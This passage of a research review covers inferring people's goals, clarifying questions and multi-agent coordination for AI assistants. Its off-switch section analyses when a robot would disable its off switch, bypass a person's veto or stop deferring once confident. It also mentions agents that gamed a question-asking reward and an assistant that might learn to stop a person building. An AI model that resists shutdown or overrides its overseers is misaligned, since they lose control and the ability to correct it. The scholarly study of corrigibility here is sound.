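| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Literal assistant | – | 65% | – | 64% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | – | – |

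"Correct help" is the share of the chosen forms of help that were among the best available. The literal assistant's gem-puzzle figure comes from the better of its two versions. No method could give the true goal a probability of 1 every time, because some problems fit several goals equally well. CLIPS often gave the right help anyway, for instance by unlocking the door that led to two of the likely gems. In the gem puzzle, the other methods that produced full plans needed 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps to reach the person's goal.

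The comparison between CLIPS and its stripped-down versions is the most informative because they differ only in the evidence they use. In the gem puzzle, actions alone did little better than guessing among four gems, but adding them to words raised the probability of the true goal from 0.55 to 0.74. However, the assistance tests used a simulated person who followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes. A real person who leaves the assistant out of her plans or changes her mind would be harder to help.

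The result for GPT-4V, a 2023 model, is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4V received the rules and a picture of the last moment of each scene, while CLIPS worked from an exact symbolic map, so the test measured visual perception as well as reasoning about goals. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published rerun of these problems with a newer model, so it is unclear whether CLIPS would still do better.

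### Giving the language model more of the work

CLIPS can consider only goals on its list and actions in its PDDL file. Several newer methods avoid this limit by using a language model to generate the possible goals, the probabilities, or both.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates nearly all of the process. Given a story and a question about a character's mind, a language model picks out the relevant facts and suggests which mental states to include, such as a goal and a belief. It proposes a few possible values for each and estimates every probability in the model. A program then applies Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another mental state or looks further back in the story. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM consistently achieved the best results to date on several theory-of-mind benchmarks.

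*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces thought tracing, a method closer to SIPS. A language model writes four hypotheses, in ordinary sentences, about what a character is thinking. After each event, it updates the hypotheses and rates how likely the character's action would be under each, on a six-option scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The algorithm turns these ratings into weights and draws new hypotheses when a few hold most of the weight. It then gives the language model the story and a summary of the hypotheses.

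One of the tests asks about a person searching a house for an object. Some questions concern what the person believes and others what the person wants. The percentages of correct answers moved in opposite directions:

| Language model | Beliefs, alone | Beliefs, with tracing | Goals, alone | Goals, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 78.4 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0 | 59.8 | 42.9 | 27.6 |
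| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.6 | 75.5 | 28.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.0 | 60.8 | 32.7 | 29.6 |

When the models used step-by-step reasoning as well as thought tracing, all four except Llama did better on goals than they had alone. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 60.2 per cent on goals without tracing. Thought tracing produced larger gains on other tests. It raised GPT-4o from 59.5 to 76.0 per cent on stories about false beliefs, for example. The results on goals are weak support for using it in an assistant that mainly needs to know what somebody wants.

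Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues tried the idea with a real robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (August 2026). A person and a robot arm built a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each had information only about how the finished structure should look from their own side. For each of four views the person might have, a language model predicted what the person would do and compared the prediction with what the person had done. The robot used the resulting scores as likelihoods in Bayes' rule, and ordinary code checked that each of its moves was physically possible.

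With this system, five participants finished in an average of 5.2 steps. They needed 6.4 steps when the robot used the same language model for planning but did not infer their goal. A robot trained by reinforcement learning averaged 10.2 steps, and four of the five participants gave up on it. With the full system, the robot's average belief in the correct view rose after each of its two updates. But a difference of 1.2 steps among five people could easily be due to chance, and the robot received the four candidate views in advance.

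The language-model planner looked weaker in simulations without people. Two copies of it completed only 6 of 10 structures within 15 steps, while two reinforcement-learning agents completed all 10 in an average of 5 steps. The people in the study may have made up for some of the planner's weaknesses.

### When the scores are not probabilities

These methods multiply a language model's scores as if they were well-calibrated probabilities, so small errors build up. Suppose two goals start out equally likely and each of four actions really favours one of them by 1.5 to 1, but the language model's scores favour it by 3 to 1. After four actions, the assistant is 99 per cent confident in that goal when it should be 84 per cent confident. It may then act when it should have asked a question. Thought tracing can also underestimate evidence, because its six-option scale may be too coarse to capture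 the strength of an action that a planner would calculate to be a thousand times more likely under one goal than another.

Verbal ratings also tend to favour vague hypotheses. In a proper human model, the probabilities of all the actions a person could take add up to one. A vague goal, such as "she is looking for something", spreads its probability over many actions, so each gets only a little. But a language model that rates one action at a time can rate all of them "very likely", so the vague goal keeps a high weight whatever the person does.

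AutoToM's test for when to stop adds a further risk. It scores a model of the character's mind by

U = −H − α × (number of mental states in the model)

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, and α sets the cost of a more complex model. With two possible answers, a belief of 95 per cent has an entropy of 0.20 and a belief of 60 per cent has 0.67. The more confident model therefore scores higher even if its confidence is misplaced, and an overconfident language model can end the search before it has considered the fact that would have changed the answer.

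Reading probabilities directly from the language model may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that the verbal options gave better and more stable results, and most commercial services did not provide the probabilities they needed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did use such probabilities in CLIPS, but they chose older base models, which had not been trained as chat assistants, because these models' probabilities were more spread out. Mangalindan and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty as future work, along with having the robot ask for clarification when its confidence is low.

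An engineer can avoid some of these problems by using the language model to write a model of the situation and a planner to calculate the likelihoods. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) has a language model translate a written account of a scene into PDDL. A planner then finds the lowest-cost route to each goal, and the Boltzmann formula converts these costs into a probability for each action. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) also builds a model of the agent from the description. Likelihoods calculated this way add up to one, and an engineer can trace a surprising belief back to a particular cost or to the value of β. But they can still be wrong if the language model wrote an inaccurate model.

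## Choosing helpful actions while unsure of the goal

An assistant often has to act before it is certain of the goal. Suppose a person takes a bowl from the cupboard, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to her wanting cereal and 0.3 to soup.

The usual rule is to minimise expected cost. For each possible goal g, a planner calculates Q_g(s, a), the total cost of reaching g if the assistant takes action a in state s and follows the best plan for g from then on. The assistant averages these costs over its belief b and takes the action with the lowest average:

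a* = the action a that minimises Σ b(g) × Q_g(s, a)

If the person might want either cereal or soup, this rule makes the assistant fetch a spoon first, because both need one. CLIPS, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, uses this rule, which is why it preferred the door that led to two of the likely gems.

### The QMDP shortcut

Q_g is the cost for a planner that knows the goal is g. Averaging these costs therefore assumes that the assistant will know the goal from the next step on, whatever it does now. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced this approximation, called QMDP. It is fast because it needs only an ordinary plan for each goal.

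Say that fetching the right item costs 2. Fetching the wrong one costs 8, because the assistant has to take it back and start again. Asking the person costs 1, and waiting for a turn costs 0.5. She is standing still, so the assistant learns nothing by waiting. Full belief planning, which works out how each action would change the assistant's belief, gives a different answer from QMDP:

| Action | Cost according to QMDP | Cost according to full belief planning |
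|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cereal | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Ask | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Wait | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 |

With QMDP, the assistant waits. Its belief is still 0.7 on the next turn, so it waits again. After two turns, waiting has cost as much as asking would have, and the assistant will keep waiting as long as she stands still. A full belief planner asks, because it takes into account that after waiting it would know no more about her goal and would still face a cost of 3.

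Without the option to wait, the QMDP assistant would ask a question, but it would pick a useful one only by luck. QMDP assumes that any action will reveal the goal, so it would rate a question about the weather as highly as one about breakfast. The CLIPS paper acknowledges this weakness and says that an assistant needs belief planning to ask questions.

An answer here can be worth at most 3.8 − 2 = 1.8, the difference between acting now and acting with full knowledge. This difference is the value of information, and the assistant should ask whenever it exceeds the cost of asking. With these numbers, the assistant should keep asking until one item has a probability of at least 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If the person might mishear the question, a single question is worth asking only if her answer would be right more than about 87 per cent of the time.

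If she is moving around, waiting may be better than asking. Suppose each turn there is some chance that her next action will reveal her goal. The penalty for waiting a turn is half the penalty for asking, so waiting is better once that chance is above one half. This is the main defence of QMDP in shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot helps. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) argues that the robot hardly needs to seek information there, because the user provides input all the time and would probably find questions frustrating.

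*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains that in full belief planning, asking and fetching are two kinds of action. The engineer therefore needs no special rule for questions. But the planner has to consider every response to every action. With ten actions and ten possible responses to each, every further step of lookahead multiplies the work by 100.

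### How AssistanceZero plans

In the Minecraft building game, the assistant can't see the blueprint, and there are far too many possible houses to list. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a common model-free algorithm, using a fixed imitation of a human builder as its partner, but the assistant built nothing useful.

They think the reward was too noisy to learn from. A wrong block lowers the reward as much as a correct one raises it, so placing a block increases the reward on average only if the assistant is more than 50 per cent sure of it. Early in training the assistant is nearly always wrong, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to stop building. The reward also includes the person's successes and mistakes, which the assistant barely controls. PPO has to use this one signal to learn both what the house looks like and how to act on that knowledge.

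AssistanceZero separates the two problems. It extends AlphaZero, whose tree search needs to know the reward and the next state after each move. In an assistance game, both depend on a goal that the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero has a network that predicts them. From the history of the game so far, the network produces four outputs:

- a policy, which gives a probability to each action the assistant could take
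- a value, which estimates the total reward still to come
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each block type in every cell of the finished house
- a prediction of the person's next action

The goal and action predictions get a much clearer training signal than PPO does. The simulator has the blueprint during training, so it can correct the goal prediction in every cell, even if the assistant has placed no blocks.

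To choose a move, the assistant simulates many possible continuations of the game. At each point in a simulation, it picks the action a with the highest score:

Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √(total visits to h) / (1 + visits to a)

Here h is the history, Q is the average reward found so far after taking a, π is the network's policy, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. An action can score well because it has worked in earlier simulations, or because the policy gives it a high probability and the search has hardly tried it. The search then draws a human action from the network's prediction, updates the blocks, and calculates the average reward over the predicted houses. When it reaches a history it has not visited before, it adds the network's estimate of the reward from the rest of the game and passes the total back up the tree. After the search, the assistant favours the actions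 that were tried most often.

Each simulated history includes the person's response, and the network revises its goal prediction after every response. The search can therefore value an action for what the assistant would learn from it, which QMDP cannot do. The players in this game can't talk, so the assistant learns only by watching what the person builds or removes.

This table compares the methods over 1,000 test games with the imitation model as the builder. Human actions are the blocks the simulated person placed or broke:

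| Assistant | House finished | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO had an extra training signal for placing the right blocks and received reward only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

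Most of AssistanceZero's advantage comes from how it learns. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and used only the policy output. A version without a memory of earlier moves built nothing useful.

### Results with simulated and real builders

Laidlaw and colleagues trained and tested the assistant with piKL, their most lifelike model of a builder, for the main comparison. On its own, the simulated builder needed 245 actions to finish 90 per cent of a house. With AssistanceZero, it needed 179, about 27 per cent fewer, and the pair finished 93 per cent. The assistant built 26 per cent of the house.

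Two assistants trained by imitation barely helped. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool does, and left the builder with 240 actions to take. The other started from the same network and was then trained further on recordings of an expert human assistant, a method called supervised fine-tuning. It built 3 per cent of the house and left the builder with 241 actions to take.

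Sixteen people then took part in a user study. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

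Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. A person who breaks a block at that height probably wants a lower wall, so the network's prediction changes for the whole row.

Sixteen people are enough to show that the assistant helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for AssistanceZero and the expert, 3.1 ± 0.4 and 4.0 ± 0.5, meet at 3.5. The fine-tuned assistant was also a weak baseline, since it was trained on expert recordings from only nine games.

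The study doesn't compare assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chat assistants, in which people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF doesn't fit the game well, because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a judge can't easily say whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. They add that fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models. Leaving RLHF out is reasonable, but the paper presents assistance games as an alternative to it, and the results don't show that they work better.

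### Deciding when to ask in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to train a chat assistant in this way. The actions would be messages, and the goals would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The reward would depend on the whole conversation, so the assistant would gain by asking a question early.

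Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the assistance game to language models without any training. Their method, REVOIR, does its planning while the conversation is going on:

1. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and rates how well each fits the conversation. These ratings serve as the belief.
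2. For each of several candidate questions, the model imagines the answer the user would give under different guesses, updates the belief, and estimates how good its next action would then be.
3. REVOIR subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing the answer. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

One test used a text-based kitchen with over 230 objects, where the assistant had to cook for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. For users it had no examples of, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of preferences when it had descriptions of other users to draw on, and 49.5 per cent when it had none. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked scored about 6 percentage points lower than REVOIR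 with the descriptions. The comparison of question counts favours REVOIR because the earlier methods had no incentive to ask fewer questions. But REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the others could ask as they went along.

Many earlier systems ask the question that most reduces their uncertainty, which can waste the user's time. If only the white bowls are clean, asking whether the user prefers blue or green ones removes some uncertainty but doesn't change what the assistant will do. In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, two versions of this approach gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

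REVOIR also allows for the chance that the user will correct a mistake. In the breakfast example, suppose the person can say "no, the soup" before the assistant has gone far, which lowers the cost of a wrong choice from 8 to 4. Fetching the cereal then has an expected cost of 2.6, compared with 3 for asking, so the assistant should start without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a small Llama model. When they let users correct answers, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more.

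Language models do not seem to make this calculation on their own. When GPT-5.4-mini had more time to reason, it asked fewer questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to its first interpretation. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave language models part of a person's goal in a planning problem and asked them to find the rest. In one set of problems, Qwen, generally the strongest model, found 75 per cent of the hidden conditions, but a plan that misses even one condition fails.

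*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trained agents by rewarding questions that revealed more about the user's goal. The agents soon learned to repeat a vague question, such as whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user gave them the next detail each time. The researchers had to train with a stricter simulated user.

REVOIR has so far interacted only with simulated users, although human judges agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases about whether to accept an answer. It also looks only one question ahead. If the assistant needs to know both which cupboard and which shelf, neither answer is much use alone, so REVOIR may ask neither question, even when asking both would be worthwhile.

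### Why an unsure assistant accepts an off switch

Letting a person veto an action is another way to ask her what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to argue that a robot unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off.

In the game, the robot has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but only she knows what the action is worth to her.

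Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise:

Act: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Defer to a person who never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is better by 6, which is the value of the information in her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational person, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The robot learns from being switched off that the action would have been a mistake, so it doesn't need an instinct for obedience.

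People make mistakes, so let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad. Blocking good actions lowers the expected value of deferring by 7e, and allowing bad ones lowers it by 6e, so deferring is worth 7 − 13e. This is more than the 1 the robot gets by acting as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. If the person decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 0.5 and the robot should act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

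Making the robot less sure of everything can make it safer, but also less useful. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but also choose worse actions, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the off-switch argument

The calculation assumes that interrupting the person doesn't reduce the payoff. If it reduces the payoff by more than 6, the robot should act without interrupting her, even if she never makes mistakes.

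It also assumes that she knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code to delete some files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

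| Operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and blocking it on version 1.0. The pair then averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They average 7/4 if the assistant defers only when it has the code for 2.0 and runs the code for 1.0 without asking, since the most that code can lose is 1. So even when the person is perfectly rational, the assistant sometimes bypasses her.

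The assistant can fix this by telling her which code it has. She can then make every decision, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed. But giving the person only somewhat more information sometimes makes the best assistant defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should, but these conditions include the agent knowing what the person has observed and the person never asking for a shutdown when none is needed.

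A more basic objection is that deference fades as the robot learns. With the same payoffs as before, the error rate it tolerates falls quickly as it becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

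Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a robot may do better still if it learns what it can from people and then stops deferring to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from her decision about the off switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and decide for itself.

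A defender can reply that a good assistant ought to behave this way. If the robot is right to be 99 per cent sure and the person errs 5 per cent of the time, letting her decide lowers her average payoff by about 0.3. The robot stops deferring only when it has learned what she wants, and by then she has little to gain from stopping it.

The reply depends on the robot having learned the right thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the dispute as one between Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It describes a hypothetical AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about which colour they prefer. Such an AI might let people correct its choice of colour, but it would treat any objection to the paperclips as a mistake.

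*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how a programming error can make a robot ignore what a person tells it. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot calculates the −50 as +54. Since 2 and 54 are both better than 1, this robot takes the risky action whatever the person says. The error and the bad case coincide 5 per cent of the time, which gives an average loss of 2.5, more than the person can gain when all goes well.

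An off switch doesn't help her if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by continuing. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to stop on command, she can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. She then averages 0.9. Carey concludes that engineers should rely on one small, verified shutdown module, because they are more likely to get that right than to get every part of the robot's beliefs about human values right. This can still fail, because a robot that knows about the module may avoid any situation where someone could use it.

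The robot can also look for signs that its model is wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found that a robot with a good model of an imperfect person can always do better than one that follows her orders literally, but it performs worse when the model is wrong. They suggest that robots err on the side of obedience. In one of their proposals, the robot obeys at first and checks whether its model could have predicted the orders. Carey objects that any such test catches only some kinds of error.

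An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee all five standard criteria for corrigibility across a broad class of problems. It instead proposes several separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after ruling out actions that would interfere with shutdown, tamper with its rewards or cause a catastrophe. This protects the off switch no matter how sure the agent becomes about what people want, but the designers must specify the safety rewards correctly.

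## Coordinating with unfamiliar teammates

Two cooks who both want to serve a salad still have to settle who chops the tomato and who chops the lettuce. If they have never worked together and can't talk, each has to work this out from what the other does. An AI agent faces the same problem when it works with a partner it has never trained with, which researchers call ad hoc teamwork or zero-shot coordination. The fork-fetching assistant had to find out what the person wanted, whereas here both players know they share a goal, but neither knows how the other plans to divide the work.

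Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Too many cooks* that dividing the work is not always right. If only one cook can reach the tomatoes and only the other can reach the knife, they have to work together to chop a tomato. Whether they work together or apart, they also have to keep out of each other's way.

### Beliefs about who is doing what

In Bayesian delegation, Wang and colleagues' method, an agent keeps a belief over allocations, each of which assigns a sub-task to every agent. Two cooks and two sub-tasks give four allocations, because the cooks can split the sub-tasks in two ways or work together on either one. The agent first rules out any allocation with a sub-task that nobody can start yet, such as plating lettuce that is still whole, and gives more weight to allocations that take less time. It then watches everyone's moves and updates its belief by inverse planning, using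 the Boltzmann formula.

Suppose the tomato is to the right and the lettuce to the left. The agent hasn't moved yet, and its partner steps right. As in the corridor example with β = 1, this step has a probability of 0.88 if the partner is going for the tomato and 0.12 if the partner is going for the lettuce:

| Agent's task | Partner's task | Belief before | Belief after the partner steps right |
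|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | Tomato | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Tomato | Lettuce | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Tomato | Tomato | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Lettuce | Lettuce | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The agent acts on the most likely allocation, so it steps left towards the lettuce. It then counts its own step as evidence too, which raises the probability of that allocation to 0.92. CLIPS ignores the assistant's own actions, but here the agent is inferring the division of labour, which both cooks' moves help to decide. The partner also saw the step, so counting it helps keep the two cooks' beliefs consistent.

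This can go wrong when the cooks move at the same time. If both step right at the start, the most likely allocation, with a probability of 47 per cent, is that they chop the tomato together, although one cook would be enough.

If the allocation gives the cooks different tasks, the agent predicts its partner's route as if everyone else were standing still, and plans its own route around that. If they share a task, the agent plans as though one controller moved both cooks, and carries out its own part. Agents that plan this way discover that one can pass a tomato to the other across a counter.

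Wang and colleagues tested the method in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe based on Overcooked. This table gives the average number of steps that teams of identical agents needed, with a limit of 100:

| Type of agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same starting belief, but never updates it | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Updates its belief, but starts with equal probabilities | 50.4 | 56.8 |
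| Never considers sharing a task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Takes the quickest task and ignores the others | 71.1 | 75.9 |

Most of the advantage came from the starting belief. With two agents, a sensible starting belief saved about 15 steps, while watching the partner saved only about 2. Watching mattered more with three agents and in recipes that the cooks could finish in several orders.

The results with unfamiliar partners were closer. When Wang and colleagues paired each agent with the other types, Bayesian delegation needed 48.3 steps on average and the version with equal starting probabilities needed 48.8, a difference smaller than the standard error. But Bayesian delegation did help weak partners. Two agents that ignored each other needed 71.1 steps, while a pair made up of one such agent and a Bayesian delegation agent needed 58.9.

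Forty-five people watched short scenes and judged which sub-task each cook was doing, but none of them played. Bayesian delegation matched their judgements better than the four other agents did. Real players may be harder to interpret. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that infers its partner's capabilities, which stay the same from one task to the next. The researchers recorded 15 people playing Overcooked 225 times and found that their paths often differed substantially from a planner's, so an agent that expects the planner's path will misread some of these people.

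### How deeply to reason about a partner

When a Bayesian delegation agent plans around its partner's route, it assumes that the partner isn't doing the same. It could also consider that the partner is planning around the agent, or that the partner expects the agent to plan around it. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's robots nested models in this way until they had no more information to use. A level-k agent stops at a fixed depth, k. At depth 0, it treats its partner as part of the surroundings. At any greater depth, it assumes that its partner is exactly one level below it.

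Reasoning more deeply doesn't always help. Suppose two waiters keep crossing between a kitchen and a dining room in opposite directions, each using one of two doors. Both get through if they choose different doors, but if they choose the same one, they block each other and have to try again. Suppose they have just met at the left door.

- A waiter at depth 0 expects the other to use the left door again, and switches to the right one.
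- A waiter at depth 1 expects the other to switch, and stays at the left door.
- A waiter at depth 2 expects the other to stay, and switches to the right door.

| | Other waiter at depth 0 | Other waiter at depth 1 | Other waiter at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Depth 0** | Both switch and collide | Both get through | Both switch and collide |
| **Depth 1** | Both get through | Both stay and collide | Both get through |
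| **Depth 2** | Both switch and collide | Both get through | Both switch and collide |

The waiters get through only if their depths differ by one. Otherwise they keep colliding, because each applies the same rule again after every failure. Two waiters at depth 0 meet at the right door, then at the left, then at the right again. A waiter at depth 2 reasons further but makes the same choice as one at depth 0.

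In a simulation from Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues' *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), two agents had to swap opposite corners of a three-by-three grid. When neither predicted the other's route, both headed for the central square and got stuck. When one did, it went around the edge and the pair no longer got stuck. The researchers never tested a pair in which each agent could predict the other's route.

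Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, measured the effect with agents built on the language model Llama 3.3. One test was a version of the two-door problem. In each of 15 rounds, the agents earned 5 points if they chose different options, and every game began just after a failure to do so. When the agents could see only each other's last choice, every pair whose depths differed by one scored the full 75 points, and every other pair scored 0. In an Overcooked kitchen with a limit of 100 steps, pairs whose depths differed by one finished in 44 to 51 steps on average, while the others took 84 to 100.

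Mu and colleagues then built an agent that adapts to its partner's depth. It simulates three partners, at depths 0, 1 and 2, and uses each to predict the real partner's next move. One version uses the prediction from the simulated partner with the fewest mistakes so far. Another picks a simulated partner at random, favouring those with fewer mistakes. The agent then chooses the best action given that prediction. It learns about its partner's depth only when the three depths would lead to different moves. In Overcooked, this first happened when both players approached the pot. A partner at depth 0 walked into the same square as the agent, while one at depth 1 waited.

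In the two-option game, the first version scored 70 or 75 points with every partner of fixed depth. But two copies of it scored 0 together, because each was adapting to the other at the same time. Two copies of the version that picks at random averaged 68, since a random choice can break the deadlock.

The test conditions exaggerate how much depth matters. Mu and colleagues made the kitchen fully symmetrical, so nothing in its layout indicated who should go first. When they added a third option to the game and made the agents more random, some mismatched pairs scored 66 points, while one matched pair scored only 46.5.

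In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) retested the adaptive method in three standard Overcooked kitchens with a smaller language model, Qwen3-8B. It scored 98.9 on average, compared with 94.7 for the plain model. The plain model scored 98.7 when it reasoned three times and acted on the majority choice, so adapting the depth helped hardly more than majority voting. The researchers' own method, which trains an agent to predict a short numerical summary of its partner's reasoning, scored 106.7. The summary can represent several possible intentions at once. An agent that was told its partner's next action scored 117.7, so better prediction could still raise scores considerably.

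### Planning as a pair

If each waiter's choice depends on what the other will predict, their reasoning has no natural stopping point. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* (Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan, 2022) describes the same difficulty in ordinary life. An author hands a friend a copy of a new book, either as a gift or just to look at. The friend has to guess what the author means, and the author has to guess how the friend will take it. Either reading is consistent if both people adopt it, so consistency alone doesn't determine which they should choose.

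Chater and colleagues argue that people solve this problem by asking what "we" should do. In their theory, virtual bargaining, each person works out what the two would agree on if they could talk. If one waiter is carrying a heavy tray and the left door is wider, both can work out that this waiter should have the left door, without predicting what the other predicts. When the two doors and the two waiters are exactly alike, though, an imagined agreement doesn't settle the matter either, so they need a convention, such as keeping to the right, or a way to break the tie at random.

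Joint-intention models, such as Kleiman-Weiner's model of a pair as one agent with two bodies, implement this idea in a program. *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* applies it to choosing a goal. Several hunters chase prey on a screen and must corner one animal together. Each simulated hunter imagines a single "We" that controls the whole team, and uses Bayesian inference on everyone's movements to work out which animal "We" are after. The hunters may disagree at first, but their inferences tend to converge because each hunter's pursuit becomes evidence for the others.

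Teams of people and teams of "We" hunters both committed to one animal and caught it, however many animals there were. Hunters trained by reinforcement learning to share the reward did not, and in one example three of them chased three different animals and caught none. Teams that mixed people with "We" hunters did as well as teams of people alone, but mixed teams did worse the more reward-sharing hunters they had.

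A joint plan works only if the partner is also planning for the pair. If one cook waits at the counter for a tomato that the other doesn't intend to pass, the salad never gets made. When the partner ignores the agent, it is better for the agent to reason at depth 1 and work around what the partner is likely to do. Bayesian delegation can switch between joint planning and depth-1 reasoning because its belief covers both shared and separate tasks. But it has trouble with the end of a shared task. An agent that has just passed lettuce to its partner to chop doesn't realise that its own part is finished, so it can't look ahead to the next job.

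### Noticing that a partner has changed plans

An agent can know what its partner is doing and still get in the way. Suppose it starts washing plates because its partner is chopping, and then the partner stops and heads for the sink. The agent may update its belief at once, but if it reconsiders its own task only when the plates are clean, both will be washing plates.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) presents BayesBeliefAgent, an agent designed to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. The agent has 27 skills, each a job that takes several moves. A language model chooses its next skill, and an ordinary program carries it out. A separate Bayesian module estimates which skill the partner is carrying out. It starts with probabilities based on the skills the partner seems to have completed earlier in the game,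 then updates them by calculating how likely the partner's recent moves would be under each skill if the partner carried it out the way the agent does.

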